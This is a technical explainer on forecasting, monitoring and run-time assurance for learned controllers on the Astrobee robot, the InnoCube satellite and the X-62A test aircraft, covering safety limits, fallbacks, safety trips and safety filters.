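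The test closest to Astrobee's job was a spacecraft docking under a policy trained by reinforcement learning. CORA had to check whether the spacecraft would obey a speed limit for 40 seconds from any starting point in a square 36 metres wide. After 95 seconds of computing, CORA returned "unknown". The simulated flights looked stable, but the computed set of reachable states had grown explosively.

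This growth depends partly on the method used to compute the sets. The excess in each set feeds into the next, so the errors multiply. Xie and Alanwar ran an older method and their own on the same simulated system, which was safe. The older method's set was 2.7 times as large as theirs after 17 steps and 30 times as large after 21, and its calculation failed at step 22. Their own sets stayed close to the simulated paths for all 100 steps.

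Training can also make a policy faster to verify. Sasaki and colleagues describe a simulated robot that had to steer round an obstacle. Verifying its ordinary policy took 412 seconds, while verifying a policy trained to tolerate uncertainty about the robot's state took 2.3 seconds. Engineers who want this kind of forecast should therefore plan for it before training the policy.

The proof applies only to the model. A proof that assumed InnoCube's wheels always respond at once would not have covered a satellite with a wheel that did not respond to commands for 20 seconds. Engineers can include an allowance for the gap between simulation and reality, and *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) shows how to calculate one that varies with the state and the command. That allowance holds only with a stated probability, and it bounds the average behaviour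 over random noise rather than the behaviour at every step.

Engineers can also run the analysis backwards from a danger to find every state that might lead to it. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) explains that a forward set is mainly useful for a particular set of starting states, while a backward set shows in general where safety is guaranteed and where it is not. Engineers can compute the backward set before the flight, so the supervisor only has to check whether the vehicle's present state is inside it.

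### A network that proposes a path

All of these forecasts let the vehicle take any route the policy produces. The Stanford University planner that flew on Astrobee on 13 February 2025 instead gives the robot's standard controller a path to follow. A network makes a first guess at the path, and an optimiser corrects it.

The optimiser replaces the difficult parts of the problem, such as rotation and obstacle avoidance, with simpler approximations that are accurate near a guessed path. It solves the simpler problem, checks whether the approximations were good enough, and repeats from the new path. Starting from a straight line, the usual first guess, is known as a cold start. Banerjee and colleagues trained their network on about 13,000 solved problems to provide a better first guess, known as a warm start.

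Operators on the ground sent the start and goal poses and the positions of virtual obstacles. The robot flew 18 trajectories in a four-hour session, each once from a cold start and once from a warm one, with the operators ready to take over. These were the average planning times:

| Manoeuvre | Cold start | Warm start |
|---|---|---|
| Straight movement only | 8.3 s | 8.9 s |
| With rotation | 2.6 s | 1.1 s |
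| Obstacles like those in training | 14.3 s | 7.0 s |
| Unfamiliar obstacles | 11.2 s | 12.7 s |

Stanford University's *AI advances robot navigation on the International Space Station* describes planning as 50 to 60% faster, especially in more challenging situations. That is fair for rotation and familiar obstacles, but the network slowed planning slightly when the obstacles were unfamiliar. Banerjee and colleagues say the final path was the same with or without the warm start. Their figures suggest some exceptions, because with familiar obstacles the warm-started paths needed about a third less control effort on average.

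For an operator, having a reference trajectory before the robot moves matters more than the speed. A bad guess from the network mostly causes delay.

The plan can still be wrong if the obstacle map or the state estimate is wrong, and the team avoided parts of the station where the cameras had few landmarks. It can also arrive late. Because the load on Astrobee's processor varied, the team had to adjust the optimiser's settings so it would finish within the time the flight software allowed. A late plan is fairly harmless, though, because the robot has not yet moved. The obstacles were all virtual, so the flights tested the planning but not how well the robot detects and avoids real objects.

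### When the forecast is wrong

Conlon and colleagues warn that operators who misjudge what a system can do may give it tasks it can't handle, or stop using it for tasks it can. A wrong forecast can cause either mistake. Suppose an operator had watched InnoCube's seven turns live with the simulated times on the screen. By the 60th second of the second turn, the satellite would have been 22 seconds overdue, and the operator might reasonably have stopped a turn that was going to succeed. Or they might have waited, seen it succeed, and learned over the next few turns that lateness doesn't matter. The second outcome is worse, because a failed wheel would at first look the same as a harmless delay.

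Accurate forecasts also carry a risk, because an operator who has seen twenty good ones has less reason to check the twenty-first, which may be the first made for a heavier robot or a retrained policy. Showing each forecast with the conditions it assumes and the record of earlier forecasts of the same type would help the operator decide whether to rely on it. For InnoCube, "36 to 38 seconds" would have been correct zero times out of six for the 120-degree turn, and "within two minutes" six times out of six.

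Some evidence suggests that self-assessments help. Conlon and colleagues cite earlier experiments, with simulated delivery vehicles and with ground robots, in which people made better decisions when the system reported its confidence. They had not yet tested the drone version with live aircraft and human operators, and they say it isn't obvious how to present such reports to someone supervising a faster vehicle.

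A forecast can also go out of date during the flight if the wind changes or another aircraft arrives. A ground robot can stop while the software calculates a new forecast, and Astrobee can usually hold its position, but a fixed-wing drone has to keep moving to stay in the air. Since each set of rollouts takes 47 seconds, a new forecast for a 60-second mission would arrive when the mission was nearly over.

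## Choosing what to monitor and setting the limits

Once the vehicle is moving, the operator has to judge it by its measurements, so someone must decide before the flight which measurements to watch and which values are unacceptable. Astrobee's standard system makes much of this easy because the planned path gives a correct value for each moment of the move.

### What disappears with the reference trajectory

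According to NASA's *Choreographer* documentation, the software that manages the Astrobee robot's movements checks its position, velocity, orientation and rotation rate throughout a move. If one of these stays outside its tolerance for a set time, the software cancels the move. A separate tolerance applies to the robot's position after it has stopped. Engineers choose different values for different flight modes, and entering zero turns a check off.

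Without a reference trajectory, the software has nothing to compare the first four quantities with. It can still check the final position against the goal, but only after the move is over.

Goal error is a poor substitute for tracking error early in a move. Suppose Astrobee is undocking along a straight half-metre line and has gone 10 cm forward, but has also drifted 10 cm to one side. Its tracking error is at least 10 cm. Its goal error is

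√(0.40² + 0.10²) = 0.412 metres

which is only 1.2 cm more than if it had stayed on the line. If the robot is 25 cm to one side at the halfway point, the standard system is about to stop it. Its goal error is then 35 cm, down from 50 cm at the start, which looks like progress.

Goal error also doesn't measure lateness. A robot 40 cm from its goal might be on schedule or stuck, and an operator can tell which at a glance only with a timed plan. Without one, the operator has to watch the trend, and needs several seconds of readings to see that the error has stopped falling.

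The operator can recover part of the lost information by splitting the goal error into a part along the commanded direction and a part across it, as Chapin and colleagues do when they plot their results. The operator can then draw a corridor around the straight line to the goal, wide enough for the drift seen in rollouts, and treat leaving it as a warning. The corridor sets a limit on the route but not on the timing, and it doesn't make the policy any more likely to stay inside.

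Astrobee had a position limit during APIARY. On the first docking attempt, the position error exceeded thresholds set for the learned policy, and the standard controller took over. Chapin and colleagues suspect a problem with the position estimate, related to the station's own movement, but could not confirm it from the data. They don't give the thresholds or explain whether the software measured the error from the goal or from a nominal path, so it is hard to tell how early the limit caught the problem.

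### From a harmful outcome to a number

Instead of starting from a plan, engineers can start from the damage they want to prevent:

1. List the outcomes that would do harm.
2. Trace each one back to something the vehicle can measure before the harm occurs.
3. Use tests or calculations to set a hard limit on that quantity.
4. Set a warning level that is reached earlier.
5. Decide what will happen at each level.

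Astrobee's speed limit came from this kind of reasoning. One harmful outcome was a collision with a window. A typical station window has two thick pressure panes that hold in the air, between two thinner panes that protect them. Alexandrov and colleagues calculated that the worst possible impact would stay below 2,700 newtons, which might crack the inner protective pane but not a pressure pane.

The protective pane was known to withstand 556 newtons, the force of an astronaut pushing off from it. The robot can't measure the force of a collision before it happens, but it can estimate its own speed. So the team rammed the robot's foam bumpers into a metal plate on a test rig and measured the force. The fastest successful test was at 53 cm per second, and the team set the speed cutoff at 50 cm per second.

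The Astrobee team decided early in the project not to use software to control any safety hazard, so they did not rely on this cutoff to protect the crew. Astrobee is light and padded, and its fans are too weak to take it beyond about 2.1 metres per second in the space available. The software limit protects the mission from a cracked pane and the disruption that would follow. This arrangement suits testing a learned policy because the physical limits hold whatever the network commands.

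Sometimes the right limit changes during the flight. In Catak, Altunkaya and colleagues (2024), in *Enhanced Flight Envelope Protection*, a learned system corrects the pilot's commands in a simulated F-16 fighter when they would take it outside its envelope. The system has limits on pitch rate, on load factor (the force on the aircraft as a multiple of its weight) and on angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The conventional method that they compare it with converts the load limit into an angle:

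α_max = W n_max / (q S C)

W is the aircraft's weight, n_max the highest permitted load factor, S the wing area, and C a measure of how quickly the force grows with the angle. The dynamic pressure, q, rises with the square of the airspeed, so if the speed doubles and nothing else changes, the angle at which the aircraft reaches its load limit falls to a quarter. A fixed angle limit on the operator's screen would be too strict at one speed or too loose at the other.

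The warning level depends on how fast things can go wrong:

warning level = hard limit − (fastest possible rise × time needed to respond)

The equivalent for distance from a wall is the stopping distance, v²/(2a), where v is the speed and a is the strongest braking available. NASA required Astrobee to produce 0.6 newtons of thrust on at least one axis, which decelerates a 9 kg robot at about 0.067 m/s². At 10 cm per second, the robot needs 7.5 cm to stop. At 50 cm per second, it needs 1.9 metres, and more on its weaker axes. A fixed warning distance of half a metre would therefore be more than enough at the lower speed but too short for the robot to stop at the higher speed.

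Using two levels of limits is common. The European space standards body, ECSS (2024), distinguishes warning states from catastrophic states in its machine learning handbook. Ball Aerospace (2018) describes a spacecraft display that shows a reading, its trend over the past 60 seconds and a bar with yellow warning regions. One yellow reading turns the overall status yellow, even if another is green. Astrobee's operators can also set operating limits below the hard limits of a flight mode, although NASA warns that badly chosen limits may leave the robot unable to move.

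The response has to suit the problem. Astrobee brakes if it strays from its path, but if it exceeds its speed limit it cuts thrust and drifts, because Alexandrov and colleagues wanted to avoid making the situation worse.

### Which measurements give early warning

Rates often give earlier warning than positions, since a vehicle has to be moving wrongly before it is in the wrong place. They may also depend on fewer calculations. InnoCube's gyroscopes measure its rotation rate directly, but in these experiments the satellite calculated its orientation by adding up those rates from a starting value that the team set, so errors in the rates accumulated in the orientation. A limit on rotation rate avoids that accumulation.

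Astrobee's monitor must still track position because the robot could hit a wall. The satellite has no orientation that it must similarly avoid. It has solar panels on all its long sides and collects enough power even when tumbling, so a large orientation error is undesirable but not dangerous.

Monitoring how hard the motors or wheels are working, and whether they respond to commands, can reveal a fault before the vehicle's motion does. When InnoCube's X-axis wheel stopped responding on 8 December, a check that compared each command with the wheel's response could have caught the fault within a few readings. The settling time revealed it only much later. The normal level of effort has to be measured in flights or simulations of the policy itself, because it can differ from that of a hand-designed controller. Djebko and colleagues found that their policy tended to command the wheels more aggressively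 than the hand-designed controller did.

Monitoring progress towards the goal gives a slower warning. One term in InnoCube's training reward was positive when the orientation error had shrunk since the previous second and usually negative when it had grown, so an operator could reasonably expect the error to fall most of the time. But a healthy satellite can make no progress for 20 seconds if its wheels take that long to start, so an alarm with a shorter delay would often be false.

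Estimated time to a limit combines a reading with its trend:

time to limit = (limit − present value) / rate of approach

A satellite rotating at 10 degrees per second and speeding up by 2 degrees per second every second will reach 20 degrees per second in five seconds. This estimate gives an operator more information than the rotation rate alone, but it assumes that the trend continues and is sensitive to noise because it relies on small differences between readings.

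The earliest warning may come from measuring how unfamiliar the policy's inputs are. The simplest method is to record the range of each input during training and flag any value outside it. In training, InnoCube's final policy began its manoeuvres with rotation rates of up to 5 degrees per second on each axis. On 13 December it took over while the satellite was turning at 6.16 degrees per second about the Z-axis. A check on starting conditions would have flagged this before the policy sent its first command, although the satellite settled in 58 seconds without trouble.

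That flag would have correctly marked a difference from training, but the difference wasn't dangerous. The policy had probably met similar rates in the middle of simulated turns, so a check against every input seen in training might not have raised the flag. A monitor can also miss a real fault. When a wheel doesn't respond to its commands, each input may be within its usual range, and only the combination of a command and no response is unusual.

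| Measurement | When it is informative | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar inputs | Possibly before the vehicle moves | Often flags harmless conditions |
| Actuator use | Within a few readings of a fault | Needs a baseline from the same policy |
| Speed or rotation rate | Early in a runaway | Doesn't show where the vehicle is |
| Estimated time to a limit | Before the limit is reached | Assumes that the trend continues |
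| Distance from a hazard | Early only if it allows for stopping distance | Depends on the position estimate and the map |
| Progress towards the goal | After seconds or tens of seconds | Normal delays look like faults |
| Small goal error that lasts | At the end | Confirms success too late to prevent harm |

### InnoCube's limits

The InnoCube team began with a failure mode, effects and criticality analysis, a standard method of listing the ways a system can fail, tracing the consequences and ranking them by seriousness. All the main critical failures they describe end with the satellite spinning too fast. A malfunctioning controller could use the reaction wheels to spin it up. Outside disturbances could gradually load the wheels with momentum, which would pass to the satellite if someone switched the wheels off without first unloading them. The satellite's electromagnets could also push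 in the wrong direction for a long time.

This list determines which quantities to limit. The team limited the satellite's rotation rate to 20 degrees per second and also capped wheel speed, wheel torque and the length of the experiment.

Wheel speed was the main setting. The first limits were 1,000 rpm for the X and Y wheels and 500 rpm for the Z wheel, and the team later raised them to 1,500, 1,500 and 700. When a wheel speeds up in one direction, the satellite turns in the other, and their angular momenta cancel. If both start at rest, the satellite's rotation rate is

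rotation rate = (wheel inertia × wheel speed) / satellite inertia

The wheel's moment of inertia is 5.68 × 10⁻⁵ kg·m², and the satellite's is 0.0428 kg·m² about X, 0.0422 about Y and 0.00985 about Z. A wheel speed of 1,500 rpm is 9,000 degrees per second, which corresponds to a satellite rotation rate about X of 5.68 × 10⁻⁵ × 9,000 / 0.0428, or 11.9 degrees per second.

| Axis | First wheel limit | Rotation rate it permits | Later wheel limit | Rotation rate it permits |
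|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1,000 rpm | 8.0°/s | 1,500 rpm | 11.9°/s |
| Y | 1,000 rpm | 8.1°/s | 1,500 rpm | 12.1°/s |
| Z | 500 rpm | 17.3°/s | 700 rpm | 24.2°/s |

The satellite is long and thin, and its Z-axis runs along its length, so it is much easier to spin about that axis than about the other two. Under the first wheel speed limits, the wheels could not take the satellite from rest past 20 degrees per second on any axis, but under the later limits the Z wheel could. Preventing this would have required limiting the Z wheel to about 578 rpm, so the separate limit on the satellite's rotation rate was still necessary.

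The same formula gives the satellite's spin after a loaded wheel stops. If disturbances have brought the Z wheel to 700 rpm while the satellite has stayed still, and the wheel then loses power, the satellite speeds up to 24 degrees per second as the wheel runs down. A monitor can't prevent this by switching off the controller, because the controller is no longer causing the spin. On the X and Y axes, the limit on wheel speed keeps the resulting spin well below 20 degrees per second.

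These figures assume that the wheels start at zero speed and the satellite starts at rest. If disturbances had already brought the X wheel to 1,500 rpm in one direction, a faulty controller could drive it to 1,500 rpm in the other, and the change of 3,000 rpm would turn the satellite at 24 degrees per second. On 13 December the satellite was already rotating at 6 degrees per second about Z, and the Z wheel could in principle have added another 24. The calculation also treats each axis separately, although a body that rotates about two axes at once generally experiences a turning effect about the third. The wheel limits reduce the danger, but only a direct measurement of the rotation rate covers all these cases.

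The torque limit determines how quickly the danger can develop. The team first capped the change in wheel speed at 50 rpm per second and soon raised this to 100. At 100, the satellite's rotation rate can rise each second by at most 0.8 degrees per second about X and 3.5 about Z. The Z wheel could take it from rest to 20 degrees per second in just under six seconds, and from 10 to 20 in about three. Only an automatic response is fast enough, because InnoCube's telemetry had one reading every two seconds and an operator would have seen just one or two in those three seconds.

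A misused electromagnet would spin the satellite up much more slowly. The magnets produce up to about 0.35 A·m², which gives a torque of about 14 millionths of a newton-metre in a field of 40 microteslas, typical at InnoCube's altitude. Even if this torque always pushed the same way, it would take about four minutes to bring the satellite to 20 degrees per second about Z. The team capped each experiment at 15 minutes for safety and power reasons. The cap limits how long slow failures can build up, but it is too long to prevent this one by itself, which is another reason to measure the rotation rate.

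The team tightened the limits shortly after uploading the first version of the policy, which had been trained with wheel speeds of up to 16,400 rpm and no limit on rotation rate. Software cut the policy's wheel commands to the permitted range, and the policy still worked on its first flight. But on a longer turn it might have exceeded 20 degrees per second, in which case the monitor would have switched it off partway through.

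So the team trained it further, for another billion simulated steps. InnoCube's operators recommended 10 degrees per second as a soft maximum, to leave a buffer below the hard limit. For each axis that exceeded this, the new reward subtracted

5 × (rotation rate − 10)²

The penalty was 20 points per step at a rotation rate of 12 degrees per second, and 500 at 20 degrees per second. The team also penalised large changes between successive wheel commands, because the policy might otherwise have learned to switch rapidly between extremes to get round the rotation penalty.

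Training penalized the policy for exceeding the soft maximum but did not prevent it from doing so. The hard limit in orbit applied regardless of what the policy had learned. No experiment triggered it, which suggests that the policy and the limits suited each other. The flights did not test whether 20 was the right number, and Djebko and colleagues don't say how fast the satellite could spin without damaging its antennas. Teams that can settle their limits before training will avoid repeating some of it.

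### False alarms and missed dangers

A tighter limit catches more real problems and interrupts more flights that would have gone well. Djebko and colleagues report 15 manoeuvres by the retrained policy in December 2025, all of which settled in the end. Suppose an operator had stopped each one that had not settled by a certain deadline:

| Deadline | Successful manoeuvres stopped |
|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 10 of 15 |
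| 90 seconds | 6 of 15 |
| 120 seconds | 2 of 15 |
| 140 seconds | 0 of 15 |

The 140-second deadline looks best only because the list contains no failures. If a wheel had failed permanently, the operator would have waited 80 seconds longer than with the strictest deadline. The fifteen successes help engineers estimate the rate of false alarms, but not how many real failures each deadline would catch. They have to estimate that by simulating faults.

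How cautious to be depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. A false alarm on InnoCube ends the experiment, and the operators have to reset the system before trying again. The satellite is safe when idle, so a strict rotation limit makes sense. Lateness does no harm, so a missed deadline should alert someone rather than switch off the controller. A fixed-wing aircraft has no idle state, and a false alarm that takes control away from a working controller at low altitude could be dangerous.

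Frequent checks make a false alarm more likely over the course of a flight. A monitor that checks once a second makes 900 checks in a 15-minute experiment. If each check has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, the chance of at least one is 59%. Requiring two bad readings in a row before raising an alarm reduces that chance to about 0.1%. Real sensor errors often last longer than one reading, so the improvement is usually smaller.

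This rule would suit a fault seen on InnoCube. During a test on 15 December, the measured speed of the Z wheel jumped by about 185 rpm. The satellite's motion was unaffected, so the wheel had not changed speed. If the wheel had been turning at 520 rpm, the reading would have jumped to 705 rpm, just above the 700 rpm limit, and a rule that acted on a single reading would have ended the experiment unnecessarily.

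But waiting for a second reading delays the response to a real fault. At full torque, the satellite's rotation rate about Z increases by 3.5 degrees per second every second. If the monitor needs two more seconds to confirm a fault, it has to start counting at 13 degrees per second to act by the time the rate reaches 20, and a limit of 13 will flag more normal turns. Astrobee's standard checks involve the same compromise, since the software cancels a move only after a quantity has stayed outside its tolerance for a set time.

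One solution is to wait when a limit is slightly exceeded and act at once when it is greatly exceeded. Catak and colleagues used such a rule to end bad training runs. A run ended if at least two of the three protected quantities were over their limits for two seconds, or if any one was over by 50%. They designed the rule for a simulator, where exceeding a limit by 50% does no damage. A flight version would need an upper threshold below the level at which damage occurs.

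### Why a success tolerance is not a safety limit

The success tolerances for Astrobee's learned policy, 0.1 metres and 20 degrees, describe an acceptable result. Stewart and colleagues counted the undocking on the station as a success although the robot stopped short of the full half-metre. An operator who used the same tolerances as safety limits would stop the robot before it moved, because at the start of a half-metre move it is 0.5 metres from its goal.

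Widening the limit to 0.6 metres would let the move begin, but it would also allow the robot to be anywhere within that distance of the goal, including on the far side, where there may be a wall. The danger depends on the robot's surroundings and speed, which goal error doesn't measure. A robot 8 cm from its goal and travelling at 60 cm per second is within the success tolerance for position but above the speed cutoff. A robot at rest 15 cm away in open space is safe, even though it has failed its task.

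Even the definition of success depends on the task. The 10 cm tolerance is fine for a move in open space, but Astrobee's dock can correct a misalignment of only about 1 cm, so a robot could meet the 10 cm tolerance and still fail to dock.

InnoCube's standards for success and safety are easier to keep apart because success depends on orientation and the safety limit on rotation rate. A satellite spinning at 25 degrees per second might point exactly at its target for an instant, but the 15-second requirement prevents that from counting as success. Relaxing the tolerance from 1 degree to 1.8 degrees for the hand-designed controller changed which turns counted as settled without putting extra strain on the antennas. Raising the rotation limit by the same proportion, from 20 to 36 degrees per second, would have allowed the Z wheel to spin the satellite from rest to 24 degrees per second without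 triggering the monitor.

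## Building the automatic monitor and the fallback

A safety limit protects a vehicle only if software checks it during the flight and something safer can take over. Engineers call this arrangement run-time assurance. The learned controller normally flies the vehicle while a monitor compares the vehicle's state with the limits. A rule determines when to intervene, and a trusted fallback then controls the vehicle or puts it in a harmless state.

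Engineers can use this method without proving anything about the neural network. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) note in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* that conventional testing of an autonomous controller might take hundreds of billions of hours. A monitor and a simple fallback can be short programs, which engineers can analyse with the methods they already use.

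The European guidance for spacecraft follows the same idea. ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024) advises projects to run machine learning models inside a "safety cage". ECSS points out that a machine learning function is always part of a larger system, and the cage is a way of connecting it to the other parts. The handbook supports the formal standards but is not one itself. When ECSS wrote it, the space agencies had no finished standard for qualifying AI, so each project had to define its own. ESA's *Advancing the European space industry with AI* likewise describes qualification steps that individual missions would add.

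The InnoCube team built its safety cage from this guidance. Djebko and colleagues describe a set of rules, which operators can change by radio, and a monitoring module that enforces them. The module runs in parallel with the control loop and receives all the attitude system's data, including raw sensor readings and the condition of each wheel and magnet. It checks only whether a value has crossed its limit, so it responds the same way to a bad network, a software bug or an operator's mistake.

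The module is independent of the policy, but both are part of the same attitude-control software and rely on the same gyroscopes. If a gyroscope showed 10 degrees per second when the satellite was turning at 25, the policy would receive a wrong input and the monitor would not act. The module's separate code protects the satellite from bad commands, but protecting it from this gyroscope error would require a separate measurement of the turn rate.

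### Astrobee's failed docking

In the APIARY experiment, the monitor had to act on a real fault. The astronaut Anne McClain set up Bumble, one of the three Astrobees on the station, and the robot then flew without help from the crew. It had about seven minutes, in which it made eight manoeuvres:

1. It undocked by moving half a metre straight out.
2. It turned 20 degrees.
3. It turned 20 degrees the other way.
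4. It moved another half metre.
5. It moved to a position in front of the dock.
6. It tried to dock and failed.
7. It moved back to the position in front of the dock.
8. It docked.

When the position error crossed its threshold during the failed attempt, the onboard software switched to Astrobee's standard controller, which held the robot in place. A human operator then started the second attempt, which succeeded while the station's link to the ground was down. Nobody on the ground could have stopped the robot during the outage, so it depended on the same onboard checks that had triggered the switch in the first attempt.

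This is good evidence that the switch worked on real hardware in an unstaged failure, but it is only one case. Chapin and colleagues think a wrong position estimate may have caused the failure, and the standard controller uses that estimate too. If the estimate had been drifting by 2 cm per second, the standard controller would have moved the robot at 2 cm per second while trying to hold its position.

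Astrobee's ordinary software lets the robot drift when the estimate becomes unreliable. Drifting is safer than steering by a bad estimate, but worse than braking if the estimate is good and a wall is near. The monitor therefore needs a way to distinguish these situations, such as a separate check on the estimate's quality.

### Choosing what takes over

Holding still suits Astrobee, but an F-16 can't do it and InnoCube doesn't need to.

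| Vehicle | What happens after an intervention | What this depends on | How flight or testing resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astrobee | The standard controller holds position and orientation | A good state estimate and working fans | An operator starts a new attempt |
| InnoCube | The software stops sending commands to the wheels and magnets | Little momentum stored in the wheels | An operator resets the system |
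| X-62A test aircraft | Normal F-16 handling returns and a safety pilot flies | An alert pilot and enough room to recover | The crew starts another test |

InnoCube's fallback needs the least equipment. The satellite's software disables the active controller and enters an idle state. After a set period, it also turns off the wheels to save power. This works because tumbling is safe for InnoCube.

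Even this fallback needs preparation, because turning off a fast-spinning wheel would make the satellite rotate. The limits on wheel speed therefore have to apply throughout the experiment.

A fallback can also be dangerous because of its timing. Hobbs and colleagues analyse hazards by asking, for every command, whether harm could result if the system gave it in the wrong situation, failed to give it, gave it too early or too late, or kept it going for too long or too short a time. The same questions apply to the monitor's own commands. For example, a hard pull-up may save an aircraft from hitting the ground, but it could injure the pilot or overload the wings. Hobbs and colleagues therefore list excessively aggressive manoeuvres as a separate hazard, following a requirement for the automatic system that keeps fighters from hitting the ground.

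### The X-62A's safety trips

The X-62A VISTA is a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test experimental flight controllers. An onboard system can make it handle like other aircraft or let other software fly it. This system is allowed to operate only within a flight envelope smaller than the F-16's own, which leaves room for a safety pilot to recover the aircraft after an experiment goes wrong.

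Automatic "safety trips" enforce the smaller envelope. According to Hobbs and colleagues, a trip turns off the experimental controller and returns the aircraft to normal F-16 handling, with the safety pilot in control. The quantities that the system may monitor include:

- the angles of the elevator, ailerons and rudder, and how fast they are moving
- the angle of attack, and the angle at which the aircraft is slipping sideways through the air
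- the vertical and sideways load factors
- airspeed, roll angle and roll rate
- structural limits on the control surfaces

The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, reports that the system dates from the late 1990s and monitors over 200 limits. When it trips, the outlet says, the system stabilises the aircraft before handing it to the pilot. The limits on the control surfaces are especially useful for an unfamiliar controller. An elevator has to move before the nose does, so a limit on the elevator may catch a violent command before the aircraft has fully responded.

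When engineers upgraded the X-62A to run machine learning software in 2022, they left the safety trips unchanged. Calspan's *X-62A completes first successful VSS flight* describes the unmodified safety systems as the ultimate protection for AI tests and says a safety pilot is always on board. AI agents have since flown the aircraft under these protections, including in a mock dogfight against a human pilot in September 2023.

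The trips also make it quicker to change the software they supervise. The Air Force Research Laboratory quotes an official saying that teams can update an AI agent with data from one flight and fly the new version within hours. This is possible because a limit, such as one on angle of attack, stays the same whatever the network has learned.

The trips monitor only the state of the aircraft, so they would not detect another aircraft on a collision course. Hobbs and colleagues dealt with this in their plan for a test called Have Leash, in which a network trained by reinforcement learning would fly a test aircraft into formation behind another. One program would correct the network's commands to prevent a collision and keep the aircraft inside the test area. The safety trips would protect the aircraft itself, and the pilot would back up both.

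The pilot would also watch for conditions that are acceptable only briefly, such as losing sight of the other aircraft or flying through its jet wash. The planners required the collision-avoidance program to work within the trip limits. Otherwise, a sharp turn to avoid a collision could trigger a trip that switched the program off halfway through the turn. Have Leash was a hypothetical test, so the analysis produced requirements but no flight results.

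### Intervening early enough

A fallback that works perfectly is useless if it starts too late. Suppose a free-flying robot is heading for a wall at 0.2 m/s, can brake at 0.05 m/s², and begins braking one second after the monitor detects a problem. These are illustrative figures, although Astrobee's braking is of a similar strength. The distance it needs is

v t + v²/(2a) = 0.2 × 1 + 0.2²/(2 × 0.05) = 0.6 metres

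The robot covers 0.2 metres before the brakes take effect and another 0.4 metres while braking. If the monitor triggers the brakes only when the robot is half a metre from the wall, the robot hits the wall at 0.1 m/s, even though every part of the safety system worked as designed.

That calculation assumes a steady speed during the one-second delay, but a faulty policy might accelerate towards the wall for that whole second. If it can accelerate as hard as the robot brakes, the speed rises to 0.25 m/s and the total distance to 0.85 metres. A monitor that makes no assumptions about the policy has to use the larger figure.

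A state is recoverable if the fallback can still keep the vehicle safe from there. This is a stricter condition than being within the limits now. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of an aircraft that is still at the minimum safe distance from its leader but closing too fast to avoid a collision. All of its current measurements could still be acceptable.

For a robot moving straight towards a wall, one line of algebra separates recoverable states from the others. Aircraft need more work. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a system for the X-62A, called Guardrails, that finds the answer by simulating the fallback from the aircraft's present state. It calculates a safety margin

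h_I(x) = min { h_b(φ(T, x)), min over 0 ≤ θ ≤ T of h(φ(θ, x)) }

Here φ(θ, x) is the state the aircraft would reach after θ seconds of the fallback, starting from x. The function h measures the distance to the nearest limit, and is negative if the aircraft has crossed one. The function h_b is positive if the fallback has reached a region where it can keep the aircraft safe indefinitely. The margin is the smallest of all these values. If it is zero or more, the aircraft can fly the whole fallback manoeuvre without breaking a limit and end in that safe region.

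The X-62A's fallback was a level turn through 180 degrees. The radius of such a turn is

R = V²/(g tan φ*)

where V is the airspeed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and φ* is the bank angle. At 200 m/s and a bank of 60 degrees, the radius is about 2.4 km. An aircraft flying straight at the edge of its permitted area must therefore start turning at least that far away, plus the distance it covers while rolling into the turn. At half the speed, the radius is only 0.6 km.

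This forecast simulates the fallback, which engineers designed to be simple, rather than the learned controller. It remains useful even if nobody can predict what the learned controller will do ten seconds from now, because the system recalculates the margin as the aircraft moves.

### The price of unnecessary interventions

A monitor must balance safety against letting the learned controller fly. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer, 2020) studied this tradeoff with a simulated six-rotor drone. Its autopilot followed a planned path inside a permitted box of airspace. The researchers set the random winds so that, without intervention, the drone left the box in about a quarter of flights. The fallback was to stop the rotors and open a parachute, which ended the mission.

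Opening the parachute whenever the drone comes within a fixed distance of the edge ruins some missions in which the drone was flying parallel to the edge or away from it.

Lazarus and colleagues used reinforcement learning to find a better rule. The autopilot was conventional, and the learned rule only decided when to open the parachute. In training, the rule received a penalty of one point if the drone left the box and a smaller penalty, α, if it opened the parachute. Raising α made the rule open the parachute less readily. The researchers avoided neural networks for this rule because they wanted people to be able to check it. It was a weighted sum of nine numbers describing the drone's distance from the edges, its velocity, the wind and whether the parachute was already open.

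At first, the program opened the parachute in every training flight. In reinforcement learning, the program tries random actions, so it soon opens the parachute, which is irreversible and ends the flight. If the chance of opening it is 1% at each step, the chance of getting through 500 steps without opening it is less than 1%. The researchers avoided this problem by starting training from flights that had used the fixed-distance rule.

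The learned rule beat the fixed-distance rule at every tested trade-off between safety and completed missions. It used velocity and wind, which the fixed-distance rule ignored, and that may explain much of its advantage. A hand-written rule based on stopping distance would have been harder to beat. The simulated parachute also slowed only the drone's vertical motion, whereas wind could carry a real drone out of the box as it descended.

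### Switching away or correcting each command

A latched fallback stays in control until some condition is met, and the parachute is an extreme case. Astrobee, InnoCube and the X-62A all need a person to start the next attempt. An unlatched fallback returns control to the learned controller as soon as the danger has passed, which saves time, but the system may switch back and forth if the learned controller keeps heading for the same hazard.

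Filtering is less disruptive. A safety filter passes the learned controller's safe commands to the vehicle unchanged and replaces each unsafe command with the nearest safe one.

For the free-flying robot, ignoring the delay this time, the filter can use the margin

h = √(2ad) − v

where d is the distance to the wall, and the square root is the highest speed from which the robot can stop in that distance. Half a metre from the wall, with braking of 0.05 m/s², this speed is 0.224 m/s. The filter allows the margin to shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero:

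dh/dt ≥ −αh

Engineers choose the constant α, which is unrelated to the parachute penalty above. Suppose it is 1 per second. If the robot is moving at 0.1 m/s, the filter allows every acceleration its fans can produce. At 0.2 m/s, the filter requires the robot to brake at 0.021 m/s² or harder. If the policy commands the robot to speed up, the filter replaces that command with this gentle braking. At 0.224 m/s, the margin is zero and the filter requires full braking.

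Guardrails uses a simpler calculation that mixes the two commands:

command = (1 − λ) × requested command + λ × fallback command, where λ = e^(−βh_I)

If β is 5 per metre, the fallback contributes less than 1% of the command at a margin of one metre, 14% at 40 cm, 61% at 10 cm and all of it at zero. To find the nearest safe command instead, the computer must solve a small optimisation problem at every step and do some demanding calculations of how the margin would change. Mixing avoids both, but may change the requested command more than necessary.

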